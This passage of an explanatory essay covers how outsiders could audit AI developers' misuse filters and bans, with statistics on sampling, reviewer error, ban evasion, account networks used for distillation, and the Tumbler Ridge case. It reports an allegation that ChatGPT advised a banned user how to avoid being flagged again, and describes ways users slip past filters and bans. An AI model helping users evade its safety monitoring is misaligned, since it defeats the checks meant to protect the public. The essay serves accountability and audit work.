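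In the audit, 3 ÷ 3,000 is 0.1%, so up to about 9,990 of the 9,990,000 unflagged conversations could be violations. The catch rate could therefore be as low as 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 9,990), or 44%. If the filter caught only 7,600 violations, the low end of that estimate, that bound falls to 43%.

At a catch rate of 99%, the filter would miss about 81 violations for every 8,000 it catches. To show that it missed no more than that, the auditors would have to review about 370,000 unflagged conversations and find no violations. At three minutes per conversation, this would take one reviewer roughly nine years of full-time work.

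| Catch rate to support | Violations the filter may have missed, at most | Clean unflagged conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,000 | 3,700 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 889 | 34,000 |
| 95% | 421 | 71,000 |
| 99% | 81 | 370,000 |

Even an honest developer could fail this test. If its true catch rate were exactly 99%, a sample of 370,000 conversations would contain three missed violations on average, and would contain none only 5% of the time. If the true rate were 99.9%, the sample would contain none about three times in four. If the reviewers found one violation, they would have to expand the sample to about 590,000 conversations without finding a second to support the same claim.

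The rarest kinds of misuse are the hardest to audit by sampling. Suppose the filter caught only 80 requests for help with biological weapons among the 10 million conversations. A catch rate of 99% would mean that it missed fewer than one such request, and the auditors would have to read nearly all the conversations to confirm that rate.

The 44% is a lower limit on the filter's catch rate, and a critic would be misusing it by presenting it as an estimate. The missed share that best fits a clean sample is zero, which gives a catch rate of 100%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using cautious upper limits on a risk may backfire when people put them into later calculations. They prefer to combine the sample with what is already known about the risk. That works well when everyone agrees on what is known, but a developer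 and its critics probably won't. Auditors can avoid that argument by publishing both the 100% and the 44%.

A developer could also report a percentage that looks much better but is nearly worthless. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. In statistics, accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were correct. If the filter in the example missed 9,990 violations and wrongly flagged 2,000 harmless conversations, its accuracy would still be 99.88%, compared with 99.82% for a filter that never flagged anything.

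Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, using 1.7 million comments from news sites. Their crude filter, which removed any comment containing one of ten keywords, caught only a third of the toxic comments but was nearly 95% accurate. They argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as a requirement to report both precision and the catch rate.

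### Sampling by the filter's own score

Auditors can often estimate the number of missed violations by reviewing far fewer conversations if they look first where violations are most likely. A filter typically gives each conversation a score and flags those above a threshold, so many of the violations it misses will have scores just below that threshold.

Suppose the filter in the example missed 2,000 violations, which would make its true catch rate 80%. A clean sample of 3,000 does not rule this out. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures the prevalence of forbidden videos, gives a rule of thumb that a sample must contain about 100 violations for an estimate accurate to within 20%. To find 100 of the 2,000 by plain random sampling, the auditors would have to read about 500,000 unflagged conversations.

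Now suppose that 1,900 of the missed violations are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. The other 100 are scattered among the remaining 9,890,000. The auditors read 5,000 conversations from each group and correct for the unequal chances:

estimated missed violations = sum of (1 ÷ chance of being drawn), over all violations found

Each high-scoring conversation had a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn, so a violation found among them counts as 20. A violation found among the rest counts as 1,978.

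| Unflagged conversations | Total | Number read | Weight of each find | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 95 |
| All others | 9,890,000 | 5,000 | 1,978 | 0.05 |

In a typical audit, the reviewers would find about 95 violations in the high-scoring group and none in the other. They would estimate 1,900 missed violations and a catch rate of 81%, close to the true 80%, after reviewing 10,000 conversations instead of 500,000.

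Hansen and Hurwitz published a version of this weighting formula in 1943 for samples in which the same item can come up twice, and Horvitz and Thompson published one in 1952 for samples without repeats. Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average as long as every conversation had some chance of being drawn and the auditors know that chance.

Companies already sample in this way. At Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, the chance of drawing an item depends on its number of views and its risk score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three policy areas this method yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. YouTube had a smaller gain, with more than three times as many violations in its samples and a confidence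 interval over 30% narrower.

These methods are poor at detecting violations with low scores. In the example, 19 audits out of 20 would find none of the 100 low-scoring violations. The other audit would find one, count it as 1,978 violations and report a catch rate of about 67%. The estimate is correct on average over many audits, but a developer commissions only one.

The lower limit on the catch rate also barely improves. If the auditors review 5,000 low-scoring conversations and find no violations, then by the rule of three the low-scoring group could still contain up to 5,934 missed violations. Together with the 1,900 from the high-scoring group, that means the catch rate could be as low as 51%. To support a claim of 99%, the auditors would need about 367,000 clean conversations from the low-scoring group alone, nearly as many as before. Using scores makes it less work to count near misses,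 but it can't show that few other violations were missed.

People who disguise a forbidden request are trying to get a low score from the filter. Liu points out that uploaders may switch to videos that the classifier finds harder to detect, which makes past results a poor guide to where violations are. If earlier samples contained no violations at low scores, a program that samples according to past results may also stop drawing from that range, and would then miss any violations there. Liu's remedy is to draw a fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, without regard to the score. Auditors could also rank conversations with a different model, or by signs that the filter ignores, such as an account's links to banned users.

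Auditors who divide the low scores into many narrow bands can make the result look worse than it is. Suppose they split the 9,890,000 conversations into ten equal bands, read 500 from each and find no violations. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.6% for each band, and the ten limits add up to 59,340 possible violations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding of pessimism. The auditors should pool the bands before they apply the rule, which lowers the limit to 0.06%, or 5,934 possible violations.

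The standard margin-of-error formula has the opposite fault, because it treats a band with no finds as certainly clean. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 labels, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk band had no finds.

Wei and colleagues tried sampling by score on six Reddit communities, where outsiders can read whatever the moderators left up. They labelled 400 comments from each and estimated what share of personal attacks the moderators had removed. They had no record of why comments disappeared, so they counted every removal as correct, which makes their catch rates upper limits. These ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. The 84% depends on only six attacks in the sample, which would be compatible with a rate from about 72% to 94%, so the paper's own interval of 81% to 86% is much too narrow.

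### When the reviewers make mistakes

All of these calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. Suppose they wrongly label 0.1% of harmless conversations as violations, an excellent error rate for most kinds of work. Extrapolated to 9,990,000 unflagged conversations, that rate produces 9,990 false violations. Even if the filter had missed nothing, its estimated catch rate would be 44%.

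Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and explained how to correct it. The correction uses two properties of the reviewers. Their sensitivity is the share of real violations that they recognise, and their false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that they wrongly label as violations. The share they report is then:

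reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the auditors read 100,000 unflagged conversations drawn at random, and the reviewers label 120 of them as violations. Without a correction, the filter would seem to have missed about 12,000 violations, for a catch rate of 40%. If the reviewers recognise every real violation but also mislabel 0.1% of harmless conversations as violations, about 100 of the 120 are mistakes. The corrected estimate is 2,000 missed violations and a catch rate of 80%.

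The corrected estimate is extremely sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated missed violations | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 12,000 | 40% |
| 0.08% | 4,000 | 67% |
| 0.10% | 2,000 | 80% |
| 0.12% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.13% | −1,000 | Impossible |

A negative number of violations means that the assumed error rate does not fit the data. Choosing between error rates of 0.08% and 0.12% is harder. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, the auditors would have to test the reviewers on about 96,000 conversations already known to be harmless, according to Wei and colleagues' sample-size calculations. The count of 120 could also easily have been 100 or 140 in another sample, just by chance.

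A medical example shows how much an estimate can depend on a few validation cases. In a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test had been wrong for one of 32 uninfected people. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues corrected the survey estimate for test errors in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with no infections.

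Auditors can remove many false positives more cheaply by asking specialists to reread only the 120 conversations that the first reviewers labelled as violations. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar method for estimating the company's own precision, in which two people may label the same item and a third decides if they disagree. If two reviewers each independently mislabelled 0.1% of harmless conversations, both would be wrong about only one in a million. In practice, reviewers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous conversations, so the improvement is smaller.

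Rereading these 120 conversations does not find the violations that the first reviewers overlooked. If reviewers overlook 10% of violations in both the flagged and the unflagged sample, the errors nearly cancel and the estimated catch rate hardly changes. But a disguised request that got past the filter may also get past a reviewer. Reviewers would then overlook a larger share of the violations in the unflagged sample, and the filter would look better than it is.

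Liu notes that violations may take longer to confirm than harmless items, so an estimate based only on finished reviews can also be too low. The auditors should wait until nearly all the verdicts are in.

### Meta's prevalence samples

Social media companies have years of experience with this kind of sampling, although they usually do it themselves. Meta samples content to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content its rules forbid. It draws the sample from views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once (Facebook, 2019). Reviewers then label the content. The accounting firm EY later audited Meta's figures.

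Meta's prevalence figure includes views of posts that Facebook later removed and of posts it never detected. It leaves out posts that the company blocked before anyone saw them. An outsider can't combine prevalence with Meta's number of removals to get a catch rate, because prevalence is measured in views and removals are measured in posts.

In 2019 an outside group that reviewed Facebook's methods recommended more detailed figures, including separate prevalence figures for particular parts of the world (Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, 2019). Facebook planned to adopt some of the recommendations and considered a few infeasible. Detailed figures require a larger sample, because a region with few sampled views has a wide margin of error even if the worldwide estimate is precise.

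Meta's recent reports show how much labelling can affect the result. In August 2025, Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and stated that there was "no actual increase in views of the violating content" (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*). In December, it reported further increases in several categories on Facebook and Instagram, which it attributed largely to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked.

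According to the March 2026 edition, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. That is an increase of about half, but only three or four more views in every 10,000. Meta attributes the rise to further changes in reviewer training and workflow. If Meta's explanation is right, the older figures were too low because the earlier reviewers had missed roughly a third of the violations that the newly trained ones recognised. Outsiders cannot test this explanation without the samples, and it is convenient for Meta because the alternative is that users were seeing more nudity.

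In the same edition, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta then credited AI enforcement with a fall in nudity on Facebook of about three views in 10,000, but its overview of the results did not mention the new measurement tools. A labelling change had recently raised the Instagram figure by about as much, so readers need to know whether the labelling changed again.

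A company can separate the two effects by having the old and the new reviewers label the same sample and publishing both results. Similarly, when Pinterest replaces the model that produces its risk scores, it calculates prevalence with the old and the new scores and checks that the estimates agree within the margin of error. When a policy changes, it sometimes relabels older samples so that the figures stay comparable.

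AI labelling would make very large audits affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. At that speed, labelling 370,000 conversations would take about nine hours.

The main obstacle would then be the labeller's mistakes rather than the number of labels. On test sets labelled by specialists, the accuracy of Pinterest's AI was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. This is good enough to follow a trend, but the 99% claim in the example depends on whether one unflagged conversation in 124,000 is a violation. Pinterest normally monitors the labeller's error rates and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, rather than applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to its published trend. An auditor who used AI labels would need the same human check, and preferably a model from a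 company other than the one under audit.

### Reading private conversations

Most people whose conversations a sampling audit exposes have done nothing wrong. For the claim of 99% to hold, reviewers must find no violations in any of the 370,000 unflagged conversations, many of which will be about illnesses, marriages or legal trouble. Sampling by score reduces the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it, because reviewers still read some conversations, though fewer.

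The developer can delete names and addresses before the auditors see a conversation. This helps protect people's privacy, although the remaining details may still identify someone. Deleting too much can also hide a violation. For example, a request to find out where a particular woman lives may look like an ordinary property search once her name is gone.

Auditors could instead read the conversations only inside a secure computer system that doesn't let them copy text. They would take away totals, and the system would record everything they opened. But the developer usually runs this system, so the auditors need some assurance that it shows them the original records. The developer could deposit a hash of each day's log with an independent body as soon as the day ends. If someone later changed a conversation, the log would no longer match the hash.

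Software can also read the conversations instead of people. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, Clio groups similar ones, and analysts see a description of each group. Anthropic compared the results with those of its existing filters and found violations that the filters had missed, including some in requests for translation. Clio discards very small groups to protect users' privacy, so it is better at finding a network of spammers than one person asking about a pathogen.

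In 2025, Google researchers went further with Urania, a system that uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Such systems do this partly by adding random noise. Noise that shifts a count by one or two matters little when there are 400 violations, but it can decide an audit's outcome when the true count is zero.

In September 2025, OpenAI and an outside academic, the Harvard economist David Deming, published a study of how people use ChatGPT, based on about a million conversations. AI classifiers sorted the messages by topic, and nobody on the team read them. The researchers checked the classifiers by comparing their labels with human labels on a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. An auditor could copy this arrangement, but few people who volunteer their chats are likely to be hiding a crime,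 so error rates measured on those chats might not apply to misuse.

Courts can also force a developer to hand over a sample. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations were randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, and there were more than 50 times as many as the 370,000 in the example. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, but the same kind of sample could be used to estimate how often it helped with something forbidden.

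Auditors can't sample conversations that the developer didn't keep. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their conversations, although Anthropic does not allow this for Claude Fable. Developers delete other conversations after a set time. Suppose a developer deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days but keeps flagged ones for two years. Auditors who arrive six months later will find every violation the filter caught, but only the last month's worth of those it missed. Unless they limit both samples to that month, they will greatly overestimate the catch rate.

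A person planning serious misuse also has a reason to choose a service that keeps no records, so auditors can't assume that unrecorded conversations resemble the stored ones. To cover them, the developer could sample conversations as they happen. An AI labeller would examine one in every thousand, chosen at random, and store only its verdict. Reviewers could not recheck those verdicts without the text, so the auditors would have to test the labeller on conversations they were allowed to keep.

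## Following banned users who come back

A sampling audit can estimate how many violations a developer acted on, but not whether the action had a lasting effect. The owner of a banned account may have opened another one the same day.

Ban evasion occurs when a banned user returns through a new or borrowed account. The recidivism rate is the share of sanctioned users who violate the policy again within a stated time, on any account. The two overlap only partly, because some people who evade a ban then follow the policy, and some sanctioned users reoffend without evading a ban.

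| What the user does | Ban evasion? | Counts toward the recidivism rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban and uses it only for homework | Yes | No |
| Opens a new account after a ban and breaks the rules again | Yes | Yes |
| Waits out a three-day suspension, then breaks the rules again on the same account | No | Yes |
| Wins back a banned account on appeal and breaks the rules again | No | Yes |
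| Runs five accounts at once and never receives a sanction | No | No |

Running several undisclosed accounts at once is called sockpuppetry. Some users don't need a second account. YouTube, for example, removed ISIS videos but left most of the uploaders' accounts live.

A company may also let a banned user back in. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California court ordered OpenAI to keep blocking a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his ex-girlfriend. Her lawyers at Edelson allege that OpenAI had previously deactivated his account and that a human reviewer had restored it. If he broke the rules again after that, he would count toward the recidivism rate even though he had not evaded the ban.

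### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13, according to a Canadian Press report on CP24.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said that OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

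O'Leary promised that OpenAI would strengthen this system, prioritize finding the most dangerous offenders, and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. She gave no figures or deadlines. She did not say how many returning users the system had caught, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has improved.

In April, victims' families sued OpenAI. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that one suit describes the ban as a one-off deactivation and alleges that an OpenAI help article explained how to register again immediately with a different email address. OpenAI declined to comment on specific allegations. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Families of shooting victims file suit* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying that OpenAI also emailed banned users that they could open a new account after 30 days.

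OpenAI's undated help page *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* allows a new account after the 30-day wait only for people who deleted their own accounts. OpenAI may always have made this distinction, or it may have rewritten the page after the lawsuits. Archived copies of the page could show which is true without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a statement from the same month, says the company aims to revoke a banned user's access immediately. This "may include" banning the person's other accounts and taking steps to detect new ones. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to either measure, so an outsider can't test it.

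*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. Later that month, the journalist Mark Follman described conversations from both accounts. He said the attacker used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and that the chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier conversations and advised the attacker on how to avoid being flagged again (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

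If Follman is right, the second account contained a plain statement that its owner had been banned. Software that compares only email addresses or devices would miss it, but a classifier that reads conversations could look for it. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and the company has not answered.

The case proves that OpenAI's system could miss a returning user, even one whose conversations its staff had considered reporting to the police. It is very weak evidence of how often this happens. Even if an auditor had drawn this return at random from all returns, a single miss would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with any detection rate up to 95%, because a system that recognises 95% of returning users still misses a randomly chosen one 5% of the time. And the case was not drawn at random, since the public heard of it because eight people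 died, and nobody reports on a second account that OpenAI closes within an hour.

### A company counts only the returns it detects

Suppose a developer bans 1,000 people, and 300 of them come back within six months and break the rules again. The developer links 180 of these 300 to their old accounts and mistakes the other 120 for new customers. It reports a recidivism rate of 18%, although the true rate is 30%.

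reported rate = true rate × share of returns linked = 30% × 60% = 18%

The reported rate can therefore rise when enforcement gets better and fall when it gets worse:

| What changes | People who return and reoffend | Returns linked | Reported rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 180 | 18% | 30% |
| The developer buys a better detector | 300 | 270 | 27% | 30% |
| The better detector also discourages some people from returning | 240 | 216 | 22% | 24% |
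| The developer almost stops looking | 300 | 30 | 3% | 30% |

A developer that publishes only the rate at which it detects banned users returning appears most effective when it has almost stopped checking for them. To interpret that rate, readers also need to know what share of returns the developer links to banned accounts. The developer can't calculate that share from its own records, because the returns it missed look like ordinary new accounts.

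Wrong links raise the reported rate. Two people in the same household or dormitory may share an internet address, and a detector may mistakenly link their accounts as belonging to one person. If the developer in the example wrongly linked another 120 banned people to the accounts of their relatives and neighbours, it would report 30%. That would match the true rate only by accident, and 120 innocent users might lose their accounts.

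*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) cites official Reddit statistics showing that volunteer moderators identify only 10% of all evaders. But Reddit can count only detected evaders, so "all" probably means those found by either the company's own tools or the moderators. The moderators' share of all evaders, including those nobody detected, would then be below 10%.

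Even a correct recidivism rate covers only one company. Someone OpenAI bans may carry on with another developer's model, which would lower OpenAI's rate without reducing misuse. Niverthi and colleagues mention research which found that people who moved to the social network Gab after Twitter banned them became more active but lost their audience. Someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't need an audience, so they may lose nothing by moving to another chatbot.

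### One person, many bans

Evasion also inflates ban counts. Suppose the 300 people who return in the example each open five new accounts, one after another, and the developer bans every account. It has then issued 2,500 bans (1,000 for the original accounts and 1,500 for the later ones) against only 1,000 people. If it doesn't link the accounts, it may describe this as action against 2,500 users.

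The rate also depends on whether one counts people or accounts. Only 30% of the people came back, but 60% of the banned accounts (1,500 of 2,500) belonged to someone the developer had already banned. Both percentages are correct, so the company could quote 30% and a critic could quote 60%.

Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 is also a count of accounts. Anthropic could make it more informative by publishing its estimate of how many people or organisations were behind those accounts, and how many of the bans followed an earlier ban of the same user.

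### 8,551 returns to Wikipedia

Niverthi and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first data-driven study of ban evasion. They used Wikipedia, where edits are public and moderators keep records of accounts they believe one person controls. After merging overlapping records, the researchers had 18,707 groups of accounts.

Many of these people had run several accounts at once, so the researchers used dates to pick out the returns. They paired a banned account with a later one from the same group only if the owner had created no other account, and had none banned, between the ban and the later account's creation. This produced 32,661 pairs. To keep the most persistent people from dominating the results, they analysed only the first pair from each group, which left 8,551. The groups with at least one return therefore had almost four returns on average, which suggests how far a count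 of bans can exceed the number of people.

Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban, but the gap varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. A study that followed banned users for only a month would miss users who came back later. The new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days before their own ban, compared with 18 days for the old ones, though 32% lasted longer than the accounts they replaced.

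People who later evaded a ban were less conspicuous from the start than other banned users. Before their first ban, they were active for a median of 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for other banned users. They also swore less and seldom chose offensive usernames. Evaders whose second account lasted longer than their first tended to swear less than before and choose a username less like their old one, but they returned to the same pages even more than other evaders did.

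The researchers trained simple statistical models on three tasks and scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen other account. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| Task | Comparison group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban whether the user will return | Banned users with no known return | 0.78 |
| Recognise a returning user after three edits | Ordinary newcomers | 0.85 |
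| Recognise a returning user when the new account faces a ban | Other banned users | 0.90 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.85 might recognise 80% of returning users but also flag about a quarter of ordinary newcomers. If one new account in 1,000 belonged to a banned user, more than 99% of the detector's flags would be wrong. Niverthi and colleagues therefore advise moderators not to punish anyone on suspicion alone and to keep such tools for egregious cases.

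Matching a new account to the right old one worked much better. The model put the correct account among its top five guesses 99% of the time. But it chose from only about 50 recently banned accounts, and the correct one was always among them. A developer that bans millions of accounts would have to search a much longer list, and most new accounts would have no match on it.

The study's main weakness is that it includes only evaders whom Wikipedia eventually caught. People who changed their habits enough to escape notice are missing from the 8,551 pairs, and some may be in the comparison groups, labelled as users who never came back. The scores therefore measure how well the models find evaders who resemble those already caught. For the same reason, the study cannot estimate what share of banned users come back.

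### Suspensions on Roblox

A randomised experiment can reveal evasion without anyone proving individual cases. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes two such experiments from the summer of 2024. All three researchers worked for the gaming platform Roblox at the time. Participants were at least 13, and the researchers excluded the most serious violations.

In one experiment, 511,304 users who had committed their first violation in a month were randomly suspended for either an hour or a day. The longer suspension lowered the share who reoffended from 27.0% to 25.2%. In the other, 262,745 users on their second violation in a month were suspended for one day or three, and the longer suspension lowered the share who reoffended from 47.2% to 43.4%. The effect weakened over time but was still measurable three weeks after the suspensions began.

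The most useful result on evasion comes from the period after the short suspension had ended but before the long one had. If nobody could get around a suspension, reoffending in the long-suspension group should have dropped by 100% during that time. It dropped by only 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second. The researchers conclude that users probably switched to other accounts.

Even this is probably an underestimate. Roblox counts accounts as one user if its detection system links them, so a person who switched to an account that Roblox couldn't link would seem to have stopped offending. People with long suspensions had more reason to switch, and if they also used more unlinked accounts, longer suspensions would look more effective than they were.

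The experiments also show why a recidivism rate needs a stated time period. Among users in the first experiment who received a one-hour suspension, 20.5% had reoffended after 7 days, 30.8% after 14 and 38.6% after 21. The headline figure of 27.0% is lower than the 21-day rate because it includes people who joined late, whom the researchers followed for only a few days. Two companies with identical users could report 20.5% and 38.6% if one measured after 7 days and the other after 21.

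Temporary suspensions of gamers are an imperfect guide to permanent bans from a chatbot, because a suspended player can wait for the suspension to end, while a banned user who wants to continue has to find another account. But a developer could run a similar experiment on minor violations, and compare how often people reoffend when it suspends them and when it only warns them.

### Accounts by the thousand

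In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged aim was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. To get around this, the companies allegedly used services that resell access.

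These resellers run what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", large networks of accounts that spread requests across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation harder to spot.

If Anthropic banned all 24,000 accounts, its ban count would rise by 24,000, although it attributes the activity to only three companies. The accounts also show that a well-funded operator can treat a ban as a minor business expense.

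They are weaker evidence of how many banned users return. Anthropic does not report how many of the accounts replaced banned ones, and most of those in the largest network operated at the same time, which is closer to sockpuppetry. The three companies were also breaking a rule about where Anthropic does business, and may never have had an account that Anthropic banned for misuse.

Outsiders can't check the attribution either. Anthropic says it relied on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A second developer's account gives the general pattern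 some support. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security.

Large networks of accounts are in some ways easier to detect than one returning person. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar requests. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had two accounts and produced no such pattern. A developer's success against networks is therefore little evidence that it can recognise a lone user who comes back.

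Resellers also make it harder to tell which banned users have returned. A banned person who buys access through a reseller doesn't need a new account with the developer, which sees only the reseller's account, with many customers' requests mixed together. Any recidivism rate based on accounts will miss that person.

### Four measurements for outsiders

The most direct test uses volunteers who agree to be banned. The film artist Reid Southen carried out an accidental version of this test when Midjourney banned him and then banned him again on his new accounts. In a planned test, the developer would agree to the project but not learn the volunteers' names until the end. Each volunteer would break a specified rule, be banned and then try to return.

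Suppose 100 volunteers take part. Fifty change only their email address, and the developer links 45 of them to their old accounts. The other 50 also change their phone number and device, and the developer links 15. Overall it recognises 60 of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The auditors can then correct the 180 returns that the developer reported in the earlier example:

estimated returns = returns linked ÷ share of test returns linked = 180 ÷ 0.60 = 300

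This gives a recidivism rate of 30%, with a range of about 26% to 36% from chance alone. But it assumes that half of real returning users change everything. If they all changed only their email address, the rate would be 180 ÷ 0.90, or 200 people in 1,000 (20%). If they all changed everything, it would be 180 ÷ 0.30, or 600 people (60%). Auditors should publish the results for both groups, because nobody knows the real mix.

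Auditors can use the same volunteers to measure how long returning users go before being banned again. Half could use their new accounts harmlessly, to test whether the developer recognises them, while the others break the rules again, to test whether it catches the new violations. As in a covert test, the auditors should report the share of each group banned after 1, 7 and 30 days, rather than an average time to the second ban.

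A second kind of evidence comes from the market for resold accounts. If a seller offers working accounts for $5, a banned user can return for about that much. Researchers could record prices and the number of offers every week, separately for new accounts, older ones and those that have passed an identity check. If prices tripled after a developer announced stricter measures, that would suggest evasion had become harder. However, prices also rise when more people want accounts, and some offers are scams. Researchers would have to buy a few accounts to learn whether they work and how long they stay active. Such accounts may be stolen, as Meta pointed out about New Mexico's decoys, so buying them could reward thieves.

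Police investigations offer a third check, because investigators who seize a suspect's phone and computer may learn of every account that person used. A reviewer with legal authority to see the data could select all suspects who returned to a chatbot after a ban and check whether the developer had linked their accounts before the police contacted it. If it had done so for 10 of 40 suspects, its detection rate for this group would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 41%. In its letter to Solomon, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which could also be used for this comparison.

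In this test the reviewer would count both misses and successes, which avoids the problem of Tumbler Ridge, where the public knows of one miss and no successes. The test still covers only people the police investigated, who may be more dangerous or more careless than other returning users. If the developer's own ban led to the police investigation, the reviewer should report the case separately, since the developer was already paying attention to that person.

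### Identity checks

All of these measurements would be easier if the developer verified every account holder's identity. It could then recognise most returning users by their documents, and an auditor could count them by comparing two lists.

Developers already do some tracking of banned users who return. OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't. According to its undated help page *How to delete your account*, each phone number can be used for up to three verifications. OpenAI usually releases the number 30 days after a user deletes a ChatGPT account, but not if it had disabled the account for a violation. It can therefore recognise a banned user who tries to verify the same number again, but not one who gets a new number.

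Stricter identity checks would close some of these gaps but create serious privacy risks. A database that connects people's private conversations to their passports would be valuable to thieves, governments and anyone with a court order. Some users have good reasons to stay anonymous. Niverthi and colleagues note that Wikipedia doesn't require personal details partly because exposure could endanger some contributors' careers or safety.

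Identity checks also exclude people who have no accepted document or won't show one to an American technology company. And they make wrongful bans more serious. Today a wrongly banned person can open another account, but a reliable check would lock them out until the company admitted its mistake.

Determined evaders could still borrow a relative's account, use a stolen document or pay a reseller. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened verification there. If the most serious offenders are also the best at defeating identity checks, the measured recidivism rate would become more accurate for ordinary users but remain too low for those offenders.

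A narrower system could keep much of the benefit. A developer could require identity documents only for its riskiest features, such as detailed help with virology, and leave the rest open to anonymous users. An independent body could inspect the document and use a secret key to turn its number into a code. The same document would always produce the same code, so the developer could recognise a banned user without storing the passport. The body would have to guard the key closely, because anyone who had it could compute the code for every possible passport number and match each user's code to their passport.

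## When the company can tell that it is being tested

Outsiders can search public posts, pose as customers or follow volunteers who agree to be banned, but each method measures ordinary enforcement only if the company treats the tested case like any other.

When a company can tell that it is being tested, the results can be unrepresentative in three ways. The company can fix weaknesses in the areas testers check and leave the rest alone. It can recognise testers and treat them differently, for example by putting a stricter filter on their accounts. Or it can give them a different version of the product from the public one. Sometimes this happens without any intent to mislead. Staff who fix whatever outsiders report are doing their job, but the areas outsiders check still end up better protected than the rest.

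### The searches Meta ran first

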